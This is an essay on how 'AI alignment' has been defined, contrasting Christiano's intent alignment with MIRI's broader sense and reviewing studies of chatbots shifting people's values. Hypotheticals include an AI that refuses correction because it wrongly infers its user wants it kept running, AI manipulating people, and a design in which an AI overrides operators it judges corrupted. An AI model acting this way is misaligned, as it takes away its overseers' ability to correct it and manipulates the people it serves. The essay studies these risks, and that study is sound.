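Alignment is also always alignment *with* somebody. An AI that faithfully helps a swindler is aligned with the swindler, not with the people he cheats. The definition doesn't require H to be wise or kind, and she could use an aligned AI to manipulate someone else, as Dai pointed out. If H is a group, its members will want different things, and someone will have to decide how to combine their wishes because the definition gives no rule for it. When Christiano restated the definition to Filan in 2021 as "intent alignment", he spoke of what "you" or "we" want. That wording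 suits a conversation about humanity and its machines, but it makes it easier to forget that a real AI will have a particular operator.

### Apples, oranges and life support

Philosophers distinguish two ways of reading a sentence such as "A is trying to do what H wants". Read *de dicto* (roughly, "about what is said"), it means that A is aiming at whatever H wants. Read *de re* ("about the thing"), it means that A is aiming at the particular thing that H in fact wants, whether or not A knows that she wants it. If x is a possible action, the difference depends on where the words "trying to" come:

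- De dicto: A is trying to bring it about that it does some x that H wants.
- De re: there is some x that H wants, and A is trying to do x.

Christiano intended the de dicto reading. In his example, A thinks H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H prefers oranges. A is trying to do what H wants, so the sentence is true de dicto. It is false de re, because A is trying to buy apples and H doesn't want them. Christiano would call A's behavior aligned.

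The choice between the two readings can matter much more than the example suggests. Suppose, in a case that is not Christiano's, that H is unconscious after an accident and an AI has to decide whether to keep her on life support. The AI reads her old letters, concludes that she would refuse treatment and has the machines switched off. She dies, though she would have wanted to live. On the de dicto reading, the AI was still aligned with her, because it was trying to do what she wanted.

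Now suppose a different AI makes the decision, and it is trying to keep the bed occupied because the hospital charges by the day. It keeps H on life support, which happens to be what she wants, so it passes the de re test for this decision even though it gives no weight to her wishes.

H is better off with the second AI. The argument for Christiano's reading is that the first AI would have acted differently if it had known more. A signed statement asking for treatment would have changed its decision, but no statement would affect the second AI, which would keep the next patient alive against her will. The first AI is therefore a much better starting point for designers. This does not help H, however, and the more irreversible decisions an AI makes, the less it helps that the AI would have accepted correction.

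An aligned AI should also try to do what H wants when it decides whether to consult her. Christiano mentioned three considerations: how important the decision is to her, how confident the AI is in its guess, and how annoying a question would be. One can put them together in a rough formula. Let p be the probability that A's guess is right, L the cost to H if it is wrong, and c the cost to her of being asked. If her answer would settle the matter, A should ask when

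(1 − p) × L > c.

If A is 80 per cent sure about the apples and the wrong fruit would waste $3, the expected loss is 60 cents, which hardly justifies interrupting H in a meeting. For a decision about life support, even a 1 per cent chance of error justifies many interruptions, so an AI that expected to face this decision should have asked H while she could still answer. It might not have asked because it misjudged how she felt about being disturbed. Christiano treated this kind of misjudgment as another honest mistake.

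### What is left out and what stays in

The definition sorts problems with AI as follows:

| Problem | Part of alignment in Christiano's sense? |
|---|---|
| The AI is trying to do something other than what H wants | Yes |
| Nobody can say what "what H wants" means in a form that could guide an AI | Yes |
| The AI lacks knowledge or skill | No |
| The AI is mistaken about H's preferences | No, if it is still trying to satisfy them |
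| The AI makes a moral or psychological error | No, unless fixing it is necessary to get the AI to try |
| Nobody knows what is really right | No |
| An AI with the wrong aims has to be kept in a secure box | No, because this copes with a difference in aims instead of preventing one |

The second row seems to conflict with some of the rows below it. Christiano wanted a term that would separate his problem from "understanding what humans want" and from "solving philosophy". But he wrote that clarifying the phrase "what H wants" is part of the alignment problem, and that without more clarity nobody will be able to build an AI that tries to do what H wants. He called this phrase more problematic than "trying".

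The two statements are compatible if designers have to explain what it means for H to want something but don't have to list what she wants. Similarly, a detective has to understand what would make someone guilty of a murder, but he doesn't have to be told who did it before he starts.

In the comments under the post, Christiano explained that he used "want" to mean an idealization that is hard to define, not whatever H happens to wish for at the moment. Saying what H "truly" values would only add emphasis. He thought that ordinary English already works this way to some degree, and that people would say a helper had made a mistake if he tried to get them what they wanted but didn't mention something that would have completely changed their minds. For example, an assistant who books the flight H asked for but doesn't tell her that her meeting has been canceled has not done what she wants.

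An aligned AI therefore tries to do what H would want if she saw the matter clearly, rather than simply obeying her. It may still be wrong about what she would want. Dai had at first read the definition as referring to H's current opinions, and he warned that many others would too.

The idealization makes the definition more attractive but also less narrow than it looks. Someone has to decide how far to idealize H, and which changes of mind count as corrections and which as corruption. These are the kind of philosophical questions Christiano hoped to set aside. They hardly matter for an AI that buys fruit, but an AI that advises a government on the long-term future may need good answers. Christiano's view that an AI can work out most of this for itself is plausible only if its designers have given it a good enough idea of what to look for.

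### Why define the word this way?

Christiano thought a broader definition, or the de re reading, would also be defensible. He liked it less because it would include many problems that he considered much less urgent and likely to require completely different techniques.

The claim about urgency depends on the order in which people can solve the problems. If an AI is trying to help, its operators may be able to use it to work on the problems they postponed. Rohin Shah, who defended the definition in the comments, thought it would probably be easy to get such an AI to see that it should help people understand their values and do nothing drastic and irreversible in the meantime. Dai replied that seeing this is easy but helping people understand their values is much harder.

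Christiano asked whether a broad definition of alignment would include techniques for making AI better at predicting the world. Better predictions generally lead to better outcomes, so a definition that covers everything needed for good outcomes would seem to include those techniques. But then "alignment" would no longer be distinct from the rest of AI research, and he called such a definition a "non-starter". The AI industry already works on making AI more knowledgeable, but studying what an AI will use its knowledge for requires different methods and needs its own name.

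Shah gave a fuller argument, starting from the goal of building AI that does what people want. Researchers had often divided this goal into definition and optimization. They would first specify the best behavior, for instance with a utility function, and then build a machine that produces it. Ambitious value learning is an attempt at definition. Shah interpreted Christiano as dividing the goal instead into motivation and competence. Researchers would first get an AI to try to do what people want, and then make it competent enough to succeed.

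Shah preferred the second division mainly because it puts most of the danger in one half of the problem. An AI that is trying to help may make mistakes, but he thought it much less likely to cause human extinction, though he allowed that it might build an unaligned successor. With the first division, a disaster could come from either half, because the specification might be wrong or the machine might fail to follow it in unfamiliar conditions.

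Shah also thought that mistakes would do less damage under the second division. When an AI optimizes very hard for a slightly wrong definition of what is good, the result can be terrible. The cauldron is one example of this tendency, known as Goodhart's law, for a measure to stop being a good guide once someone makes it a target. Shah expected a small loss of competence to cause small problems. He hoped that slightly faulty motivation would also do limited harm, for something like the reason Christiano gave for expecting corrigible systems to correct themselves. This hope is less secure because it relies on a basin of attraction whose existence critics have disputed, and Shah said that much depends on what "slightly worse" motivation means.

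People are also evidence that the motivation problem can be solved. Shah could easily imagine a person who sincerely tries to help him, but not one who knew how to derive the best possible behavior for his goals, let alone carry it out. This shows that good motivation can exist without a complete theory of what is good. Engineers may still be unable to produce it in a machine, and it may not survive in a helper far more powerful than the person it serves.

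Shah's remaining reasons were more practical. The motivation-competence division leaves room for an AI to keep learning from people, which is awkward to describe if the first step is to write down a complete definition. He also thought the division was easier to apply to systems with limited abilities, though not to the very weakest, since it makes no sense to ask whether a program that recognizes handwritten digits is trying to help. Finally, researchers had long modeled AI as a maximizer of expected utility and had found many negative results but few positive ones.

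In a later exchange, Christiano used a bet on coin flips to explain why he would concentrate on motivation even if this left some dangers unaddressed. Someone is about to flip a fair coin 21 times, and you have to say whether heads or tails came up more often. You can't see the coin, but you can build one of two machines to record the flips. The first is easy to build but has a 1 per cent chance of misreporting each flip. The second never makes a mistake, but you have only a 50 per cent chance of finishing it in time.

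With the first machine, you give the right answer about 97 per cent of the time, because an occasional error matters only when the result is close. With the second, you are right 75 per cent of the time, because you are always right if you finish it and right half the time if you have to guess. Shah said that the example was not a proper model of the choice between research programs. It illustrates only that a likely but incomplete solution may be worth more than an unlikely complete one. The example assumes that intent alignment resembles the first machine, which depends on how many of the serious dangers come from bad motives.

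Shah listed several drawbacks of his own proposal:

- It is imprecise and informal, while the older approach can draw on the mathematics of expected utility.
- Hardly anyone had worked on it, so it was not obvious that progress was possible.
- Many researchers would probably say that any sufficiently intelligent system behaves like a maximizer of expected utility, in which case they would have to face the problems of the older approach anyway.

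He did not find the last argument convincing, and later wrote that coherent decisions do not imply the dangerous kind of goal-directed behavior. The first two were harder to dismiss in 2018. The older approach had at least been precise enough to produce negative results, while nobody could yet prove anything comparable, positive or negative, about an AI that was "trying to help".

### How the definition fits Christiano's designs

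The definition describes what Christiano's earlier proposals were meant to achieve. An approval-directed agent or narrow value learner starts without a complete account of human values. It has to care about the right person's wishes and have a rough idea of them, and that person can supply the rest. For example, an AI that misjudges H's taste in fruit can ask her, and her answer will correct the mistake.

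On the de dicto reading, A is trying to do whatever H wants, so it would welcome the answer "I prefer oranges" as information about how to achieve its own aim. If A simply wanted apples, it would learn from the same answer that H had become an obstacle. In the cauldron story, a broom that was trying to do what the apprentice wanted would find his order to stop valuable information.

However, an AI could have the right aim and still refuse correction, as in Dai's example of an AI that wrongly concludes its user would want it to keep running if they reflected on it. Under the definition, this failure is a mistake about H, not misalignment, even if the mistake makes the AI impossible to correct. Intent alignment and corrigibility are closely related in Christiano's work, but they are not the same property.

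When Shah later reviewed the post, he connected it with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI has reason to ask about a person's goals. The formal models assume that these goals are fixed and that the person knows them. An AI that was trying to help would also have reason to ask, and Shah hoped researchers could get this behavior without those unrealistic assumptions.

The definition also suits iterated amplification, which is supposed to add ability in each round without adding new aims. Christiano needed a property that the training loop could preserve and that a weak agent and a very strong one could share. Both can be "trying to do what H wants." Having good effects on the world would not work as that property, because an agent's effects change with its ability. The definition also fits his plan to find aligned counterparts to whatever AI works best in practice, since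 researchers would need to change such a system's aims but not its abilities.

### What Christiano conceded

Christiano described his definition as "extremely imprecise". He expected it to correspond to some more exact concept that marks a real division between kinds of AI, but warned that this might not become clear until researchers had made significant progress. He thought the problem needed a name, but had no strong view about whether "alignment" was the right one.

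He also had second thoughts about his two reasons. When Dai objected that the definition made other important problems look minor, Christiano agreed that it is bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research without arguing for the change. He said he should not have written the sentence about less urgent subproblems, which is still in the post. He did not think it obvious that alignment mattered more than the problems he had left out, and mainly wanted to be able to discuss alignment and those problems separately. Later in the exchange, he partly took this back and said the sentence did express what he had meant. He explained that his definition picks out *one* high-priority problem, without implying that there are no others, while the broader definition mixes urgent problems with less important ones.

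The retraction and the partial return to his first view are consistent if one separates Christiano's definition of alignment from his view of which part of the problem was most urgent. He still believed that motivation was the most urgent part, but he accepted that this was a judgment about evidence and that people could use his definition without sharing it. In practice the two are hard to separate, because researchers tend to focus on whatever the name of their field describes.

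In his interview with Filan three years later, Christiano described many dangers that he thought lay outside the definition. Some only look like problems with AI. If AI speeds up history so much that centuries of change take a few years, a war that would have happened eventually may happen soon, and people will blame AI. He compared this to counting nuclear war as a risk of the industrial revolution, which he considered a reasonable way to classify risks but not much help in deciding what to work on now.

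He worried more about how AI would change the way people talk and think as they gradually work out what they want and how they should live together. If he learned that a world with AI and a world without it would end up with different views of what is good, he would not know which to trust, and the difference itself would scare him. He thought that humanity would get few chances to avoid this danger, as with misalignment. A society that had gone down a bad path would by then be content with where it was, and there would be nobody outside it to notice the mistake and start again.

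## The case for a broader meaning

Suppose a society gradually adopts bad values while its AI systems try their best to help it. Those systems are aligned in Christiano's sense, even though the project of aligning them has failed in the broad sense of the word.

### One word for the whole problem

The broad definition comes from an Arbital page that Yudkowsky started in 2015. The page defines AI alignment as the whole problem of building advanced AI so that running it "produces good outcomes in the real world". He meant "advanced" and "good" as placeholders for ideas still under debate. The topic included how quickly an AI might gain ability once it passed certain thresholds, and whether a machine might contain unhappy conscious minds as a by-product of its calculations. Both questions would remain open even if an AI were trying to do exactly what its operator wants.

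Yudkowsky wanted a single word partly so that people wouldn't treat building an advanced AI and getting good results from it as separate jobs. He thought "AI safety" made good outcomes sound like an optional extra. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that stay up, because staying up is part of the goal. He compared alignment to pointing a rocket, and "control problem" sounded adversarial to him, as if somebody had to wrestle with a rocket already pointing the wrong way. The site used "value alignment problem" for the narrower task of matching an AI's preferences to human ones, which it treated as the main subproblem of alignment.

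Arbital's *Total alignment* describes the most demanding version, in which a totally aligned agent can assess the exact value of any well-described outcome, and so of any action or plan. "Value" here means whatever people really do or really should value. Designers might tell a lesser AI to keep its side effects small, and then worry that it will find a harmful plan that the rule doesn't cover. A totally aligned agent needs no such rule because it can tell which parts of even a bizarre plan are bad. If it also forecasts without bias, people can trust its estimates of how good each plan will be.

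The word "value" leaves open which theory of the good is correct. Value might be what people would want after ideal reflection, or things they already prize, such as truth, love and happiness. Researchers who disagree about this still face many of the same technical problems, such as keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself. Under any of these theories, success depends on the outcome. A genie that faithfully grants a confused operator's carefully checked wishes passes Christiano's test, but it isn't aligned in the broader sense if the results are bad.

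Dai, who defended the broad sense in the 2018 discussion of Christiano's post, treated alignment as a matter of degree. He considered an AI that does what H wants moderately aligned, and one that successfully works out and satisfies her true values much more aligned. He pointed out that Christiano's definition could reverse this order, because H might have mistaken ideas about ethics and not want an AI to look for her true values. Under that definition, an AI that did so anyway would count as less aligned.

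### How sincere help could corrupt values

Dai's main worry was value corruption, in which AI changes people's values for the worse, by accident or by manipulation. He started from a known weakness of machine learning, that an image classifier may give absurd answers about pictures unlike those in its training data or pictures altered slightly to fool it. He saw no reason to think human values were more reliable. He had once thought of human failings as something like software bugs, which appear in rare cases. The comparison with classifiers persuaded him that people may behave sensibly only in a small range of possible situations and badly outside it.

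A helpful AI could easily take people outside that region. It might give them great power so fast that their moral development couldn't keep up. It might invent pleasures they can't resist, like far stronger versions of today's video games and social media. If H asked it for help with a moral question, it might offer a wrong but extremely persuasive argument.

Dai's subtlest case is an AI that searches for what its user would like best. If H asks for a retirement plan, the AI might consider a million possible lives and pick the one whose description appeals to her most. The more lives it considers, the more likely it is that its choice appeals to her because of some quirk in her values. Approval-directed agents have a similar problem with actions that the overseer overrates. A better-informed overseer could correct those ratings, but H may understand the plan perfectly and still want something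 she shouldn't.

One reader replied that people's instincts protect them from clever arguments. If a grand theory implied that killing a whole class of people would bring a golden age, people would still feel that killing so many was wrong. Dai thought instincts had the same weakness as a classifier. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. Few people have instincts that settle whether its owner may switch it off, or whether it matters if she saves the game first, ever means to resume it, or knows that identical creatures are living in other copies. Leaving the game running isn't a safe default, since the computer might do far more good with another task. Dai came to think that instinct and explicit reasoning should check each other, though both can be wrong in the same direction.

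Shah thought the analogy with classifiers was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is strange. Their reasoning has worked in settings very different from those in which humans evolved, whereas classifiers fail on pictures similar to ones they have seen. Dai agreed that friendly people with enough time might converge on good judgments. But he cited Nazism and cults as cases of people exploiting other people's weaknesses, and he expected AI to apply much more pressure.

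### Other people's AI

An AI that is aligned with Alice will not stop her from using it to manipulate Bob. Dai expected Alice to have the advantage even if Bob had his own AI to defend him. Alice's AI can learn by trial and error, because it can easily check whether Bob has come to believe or do what she wanted. Bob's AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to define the difference. Bob could refuse all outside messages, but then he could not learn from anyone.

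The contest also favors people with simple, fixed values. Someone who cares only about the glory of his god can tell his AI to block anything that might change his mind, but someone who thinks she still has a lot to learn about ethics can't do this without giving up the chance to learn.

Shah hoped that if aligned AI were as capable as its rivals, Bob's system would protect him from Alice's. He acknowledged that this would fail if defense were much harder than attack, and said he had not thought the question through.

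### Whether an operator can be wrong about what is good

Christiano described the general problem as one of steering change, since society's values will evolve and people have preferences about how they evolve. Dai objected that this wording takes a side in metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral claims are about. Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anybody thinks, just as most people believe that mathematical truths don't depend on opinion. A mathematician wants her beliefs to be true, not just to change in the ways she prefers. If realism is correct, H could describe exactly how she would like her values to develop and still be wrong.

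Suppose H tells her AI that she wants to discover her true values by some method X. Dai argued that if moral realism is false, the AI can only check that she really wants to use X. If realism is true, the AI could also use its own understanding of ethics to predict that X will mislead her, and then warn her or refuse to help. If nobody knows which is true, it could at least warn her that X might lock in her values too early.

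Christiano asked for an example of an error that a realist could recognize but an anti-realist could not. He didn't think there was one that mattered for building AI. A person can be mistaken about what she wants a robot to do, because her preferences depend on facts she doesn't know. She can be mistaken in the same way about how she wants her values to change. And if she cares about moral truth, then reaching it is one of the things she wants. Christiano distinguished three possible targets for an AI:

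- what is good in the realist's sense
- what H "actually wants", in some idealized sense
- what H currently wants, in a narrow sense

He thought the first two were similar, and said that he had never meant the third.

This removed much of the disagreement, but it relies heavily on the idealization. An AI can warn H about method X only if it can reason well about ethics. If it reasons badly, endorses X and leads her into a permanent mistake, it may still have been trying to do what she wanted in the idealized sense. The AI would then count as aligned despite the disaster, which would be classed as a mistake.

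Dai concluded that researchers should not assume the operator is a safe agent. He sketched an AI whose final goal would refer to the considered judgment of a group of idealized people, such as simulated minds living together in a safe and familiar virtual world. Working out their judgment directly would take too much computing power, so the AI would begin by learning from real people as a substitute. If the real people later became corrupted, the AI might by then be powerful enough to rely on the idealized group instead.

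That design protects people from their own corruption by letting the AI decide when they have become corrupt. If it decides wrongly, the people it ignores may be the only ones who could have corrected it. Dai recognized this conflict between corrigibility and safety. Christiano replied that an AI could be corrigible by idealized humans instead of actual ones, but idealized humans can't physically switch the AI off.

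### Would coordination be enough?

Shah accepted that these problems might be important but doubted that technical research on AI could solve many of them. Suppose an AI has a special feature that keeps its user away from a corrupting technology. If the user would want this protection on reflection, an AI trying to do what she wants will already have reason to provide it. If she wouldn't, the designers must base the AI's instructions on something other than her wishes, and she has little reason to use an AI that works against them. Shah therefore thought the main task was to get people, especially those who operate AI, to agree that questions about values are hard and deserve time. People who no longer had to worry about food, shelter or disease could then deliberate for as long as they needed. He was weakly optimistic that humanity would manage this.

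In the meantime, he wanted AI to take on responsibility gradually and to ask before doing anything its operator might find crazy. Most employees know which decisions they can make alone and which they should take to their manager. Dai asked Shah to think of the manager as a badly designed AI that is full of security holes, has an architecture nobody understands, and has passed tests on only a narrow range of questions. A much more powerful AI can't safely ask such a manager about arbitrary plans. It would have to find smaller questions that she could handle and infer from her answers what she would say about the whole plan, and if it did this badly, its questions could corrupt her.

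Dai also questioned the advice to avoid drastic and irreversible actions until people understand their values. Someone who believes that space colonization will multiply suffering would see every day not spent preventing it as an irreversible loss. Alex Turner, another researcher, replied that an AI can judge its impact without knowing the right values, by measuring how much an action changes its ability to achieve a range of other goals, even random ones. He said unpublished experiments supported this. Such a measure could keep an AI from taking drastic actions, but it wouldn't help H judge a persuasive argument.

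Dai's central reply was that coordination is hard. If people could agree to hold back corrupting technologies, they could also agree to delay AI until researchers knew how to give it good motives, and then intent alignment would not be urgent either. Shah gave two reasons why holding back corrupting technologies might be easier than delaying AI. Stopping AI development would interfere with something already under way, whereas society had few settled norms about how people should use advanced AI. People also find it easier to restrict their future selves, especially when they expect other benefits by then. Dai asked whether this would have been a good argument before AI development began, when a ban would also have restricted only people's future selves. If so, humanity should have agreed not to develop AI.

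Dai's second reply addresses Shah's dilemma more directly. H may want protection, and her AI may want to provide it but not know how, since an AI could be excellent at engineering and poor at philosophy. Researchers could try to prevent this by adapting iterated amplification to philosophical questions or by training AI to imitate philosophers. H could then ask her AI whether a new technology was likely to corrupt her, or whether a moral argument was sound or merely an attempt to manipulate her. This is technical work on AI, but it improves the AI's abilities more than its motives. Dai added that even if the solution were political, governments would be unlikely to accept its drawbacks until someone had tried the technical approaches and shown that they were too difficult.

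Christiano agreed with Dai that value corruption was a real problem. He thought it was technically further from alignment than other safety problems were, so it needed separate study and a separate name. It also didn't depend on AI, since new technology, death and military or economic competition would change people's values anyway. He thought people in charge who cared about value corruption already had a passable way to prevent it, by separating their reflection from the running of the world. In the extreme version, aligned AI would manage a person's affairs while she reflected in isolation, until she was ready to take control of her resources. He saw a bigger obstacle in the fact that most people didn't care how their values changed.

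Dai drew the opposite lesson from this indifference. If users don't care, AI designers have more influence over what happens to users' values, and a few designers are easier to persuade than every user. Christiano agreed that trying to influence changes others neglected was reasonable, but warned that some of these efforts would be close to zero-sum.

### The estimates of 2018

Christiano said that his reasons for putting alignment first were "entirely quantitative", and he gave some of the numbers. He thought there was a greater than one-in-three chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 subjective years (roughly, 20 years' worth of thinking and change). In those cases, he expected misalignment to destroy perhaps 20 per cent of the future's total value. The annual loss is therefore

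1/3 × 20% ÷ 20 ≈ 0.33%,

which he gave as 0.3 per cent a year. He guessed that working on how society's values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective.

Dai first took this to mean that value corruption would cause a loss of about 2 per cent, a tenth of 20 per cent. Christiano clarified that the factor of ten described how much good the work would do, not how much was at stake. Dai put the existential risk from well-motivated AI that corrupts human values at more than 20 per cent if superhuman AI arrived within the same period, and he gave a comparable figure for badly motivated AI. If either kind of catastrophe would destroy nearly everything of value, the same calculation gives a loss of more than 0.33 per cent a year from each.

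Christiano also outlined what a case for worrying about value corruption would need. Human values would have to be very sensitive to circumstances, perhaps enough for one generation of change to halve the value of the future. AI would have to speed up such change much more than it sped up people's understanding of how to prevent it, and he thought there might be a 50 per cent chance of this. That understanding would have to make a difference, and researchers would have to be able to improve it now.

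He didn't put numbers on every step, and different numbers could lead to either view. Suppose there is an even chance that values are as sensitive as he described. The expected loss from value corruption is then 50% × 50% × 50%, or 12.5 per cent, which is not far below his 20 per cent for misalignment. Now suppose that research could prevent half of the loss from misalignment but only a tenth of the loss from value corruption. The savings are 10 points and 1.25 points, a ratio of eight to one. With these invented figures, most of the gap in savings comes from how much of each loss research can prevent.

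| Input | Christiano | Dai | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far new conditions distort people's values | Possibly very far, but uncertain | Very far, outside a small safe region | Studies that follow heavy users of AI for years and ask whether they endorse how they have changed |
| Whether AI speeds up technology more than moral understanding | Perhaps 50% likely | Likely by default | Comparisons of AI's progress in engineering and in philosophy |
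| Whether research helps when most people don't care | Only a little | Yes, because designers can build in protection | Trials that give some users protective settings and record how many keep them |

The number of people already working on a problem also matters. Dai estimated that about 20 researchers worked full time on AI motivation, and he knew of nobody working on value corruption. As a rule of thumb, he suggested dividing researchers in proportion to the risks. By that rule, two people should have been working on value corruption even if it were only a tenth as serious as AI motivation. Christiano thought that ratio was about right. He added that one could think a problem less urgent overall and still believe that the *next* researcher would do more good working on it. Both estimates therefore supported starting a small field. Dai mainly feared that calling motivation "the most urgent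 part" would keep people from joining that field.

### Names that nobody adopted

Dai said that talking about "alignment" in Christiano's sense made him feel he was agreeing with Christiano's priorities, even when everybody knew which definition was in use. He proposed keeping "AI alignment" for the broad topic and calling the narrow one "AI motivation", following Shah's division of the problem.

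Christiano objected that using "AI motivation" for the narrow problem would mean changing most existing uses of "alignment", and he thought the more common meaning should keep the word. He also thought "AI motivation" sounded like the study of what machines want, when the task was to engineer machines that want to help, and he expected people to find the term aggressively anthropomorphic. He suggested leaving "alignment" narrow and using "beneficial AI" for the whole problem. Dai thought this was the best option on the merits, provided that everyone switched.

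Neither of them could make everyone switch, and Christiano guessed that MIRI would refuse. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, had told Christiano he wanted a term that kept attention on engineering and did not draw people into debates about bad actors or moral philosophy. Christiano pointed out that those debates fall under Arbital's definition as much as under "beneficial AI". Dai wanted a term that included moral philosophy and Bensinger wanted one that kept much of it out, which is a tension in the case for the broad sense.

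The last proposal was "de dicto value alignment", meaning that an AI aims at whatever H values, even if it is mistaken about what that is. Christiano offered to use the phrase when he needed to be precise. Dai imagined a reader who remembers MIRI's description of aligned AI as reliably pursuing beneficial goals. When a researcher expresses cautious optimism about Christiano's work, this reader concludes that the whole problem is easier than the researcher meant. Using the longer phrase consistently would remove most of the risk of this misreading. But it requires the reader to know some philosophy of language, and Christiano usually preferred to explain that he meant an AI that is "at least trying to help us get what we want".

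The problems Christiano had excluded were also hard to name. He avoided "value corruption" because people took it to mean that values should never change, and because it implied a clearer line between good and bad change than anyone could draw. Dai noted that "value drift" had a similar fault. Christiano still thought the subject urgently needed its own name.

### What chatbots do to people's values

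In 2018, this debate relied on analogies and guesses. Researchers have since begun to measure how conversations with AI affect people's beliefs and values, although most of their experiments concern deliberate influence.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested how chatbots influenced 336 people's views on American defense spending. The chatbots gave the same accurate facts, framed in either pacifist or fiscally conservative terms. One conversation shifted people's attitudes in the intended direction when the framing matched their own values, and in the opposite direction when it didn't. Existing values therefore gave people some protection against a mismatched message, but that protection would be weakest against an assistant that knows its user well and argues in her terms, as a sincere helper probably would. The experiment measured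 only opinions on one political issue, so it doesn't show that anyone's underlying values changed.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports effects on moral judgments that lasted two weeks. The 53 participants in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, using a nine-point scale. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 who returned, the average rating of acts for which the chatbot urged leniency fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 people it pushed toward strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of acts that participants had not discussed in moral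 terms barely changed.

High and low ratings tend to move toward the middle when people repeat a test, which could produce the same pattern. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this out, but their main comparison can't rule it out, because the control ratings mixed high and low scores whose movements would cancel. Participants rated both chatbots as equally likable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the manipulation. But a person can find a chatbot convincing and still notice that it is trying to persuade her. The results bear mainly on Dai's worry about Alice and Bob, since somebody had told the chatbot to change people's minds. A neutral chatbot that talked about other things had no such effect.

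*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports the closest test of well-meant help. The researchers asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first spent up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as a "thinking partner". The researchers told the models to support the participant's reasoning without recommending a decision or advocating any values. A control group read a fixed set of considerations written by the same models. Everyone then filled in a standard questionnaire about what mattered to them.

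Participants who had talked with a model gave personal interests more weight relative to their obligations to others than the control group did. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and came mainly from values connected with getting ahead. All three models moved people in much the same direction, although nobody had asked the models to do so. Participants' opinions of the models didn't predict who would shift. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which participants did without AI.

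This supports one part of Dai's argument, because help that wasn't meant to change anyone's values changed them anyway. It doesn't support his fear of lasting damage, because the participants soon returned to normal. Rahman and colleagues do cite a 30-minute exercise with effects still detectable four weeks later, but it was aimed at particular values. Someone who consults a chatbot before every important decision might still make each one while the effect lasts, and the participants didn't use one for long enough to show whether repeated shifts add up.

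The questionnaire also can't show whether the change was for the worse. For a person who always gives way to her partner, paying a little more attention to her own career might be a correction. To call the change corruption, researchers would need to know what she would think of it after hearing the other side and reflecting without the chatbot, and none of these experiments tested that.

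## What the word meant before 2018

Dai also argued for the broad sense on historical grounds. He believed MIRI had used "alignment" that way before Christiano defined it, and that the earlier meaning should have priority. He offered to research the question, but didn't know how to find out when Yudkowsky had written the Arbital pages. Those pages now have dates, and so do most of the other relevant documents, which go back to the end of 2014.

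### Russell's value alignment

In November 2014 Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, commented on an online discussion called "The Myth of AI". He warned that the objective a designer gives a machine may not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race", and that those values are hard to pin down. He wanted researchers to build intelligence that was "provably aligned with human values", and he called this the value alignment problem.

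His argument generalized the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. If a machine's objective depends on only k of the n features of the world that it can affect, optimizing that objective will often push the other n − k features to extreme values, and people may care about some of those. An objective that includes most of what people value is therefore not enough.

Russell developed the idea in a 2015 essay for Edge, an online magazine. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning should learn that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. It learns what people value so that it can help them get it, without coming to want coffee itself. Russell thought that machines should read widely and talk with people at length about what those people really want before doing anything serious. He expected this to turn moral philosophy into "a key industry sector", whereas Christiano's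 2018 definition of alignment set most of moral philosophy aside.

Russell's formal model is closer to Christiano's definition than the essay is. In slides for a MIRI colloquium, Russell described a game between a human, who knows her own value function, and a robot, which doesn't know it but wants to maximize it. The robot's aim is de dicto, because it tries to maximize whatever function she has. It lets her switch it off because she will do so only if that leads to a better outcome by her standards. But Russell also wanted the robot to learn the function. He called this "probably approximately aligned learning", after the theory of probably approximately correct learning. On this view, a robot that has learned more about its owner is better aligned with her, whereas Christiano would say only that it is a better assistant.

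Outsiders also picked up the phrase "value alignment." According to the Future of Life Institute, value alignment was among the primary objectives of the research center that Russell started in Berkeley in 2016 with a grant of more than $5.5 million. *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, quoted Russell's 2014 comment and said that AI needs to be aligned with human values.

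### MIRI's first definition

On 23 December 2014, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced a report by Soares and Fallenstein called "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". The report later got a new title, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and a new opening. The revised version cites work from 2015, so some of its wording may be later than December 2014. In it, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals".

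People can be wrong about their interests and can ask for things that aren't beneficial. Soares and Fallenstein added in a footnote that "sentient beings" might be more careful wording than "human", because they did not want to benefit people at the expense of animals or sentient machines. An AI that sincerely helped a factory farmer cut costs would pass Christiano's test but might fail theirs.

The report described three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making sure that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. Only the second requires anyone to say what is good. According to the report, the first offered the most questions that researchers could already work on. It described this challenge as finding a design that can "at least be aligned with some end goal". That goal could be good,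 bad or pointless. The report therefore used "aligned" both for having good goals and for having whatever goal the designers intended.

The vocabulary was still unsettled. In *The Value Loading Problem*, written for Edge's question about machines that think, Yudkowsky (2015) called the problem "value loading" rather than "alignment."

### Dating the Arbital page

Yudkowsky started MIRI's Arbital page on AI alignment on 26 March 2015, and it was last updated on 27 January 2017. Its definition of alignment in terms of good outcomes was therefore public at least 14 months before Christiano's post, and perhaps three years before. An early draft already used this definition, though it called the subject "value alignment theory" or "AI alignment theory". The comparison with pointing a rocket seems to have been added in a later draft.

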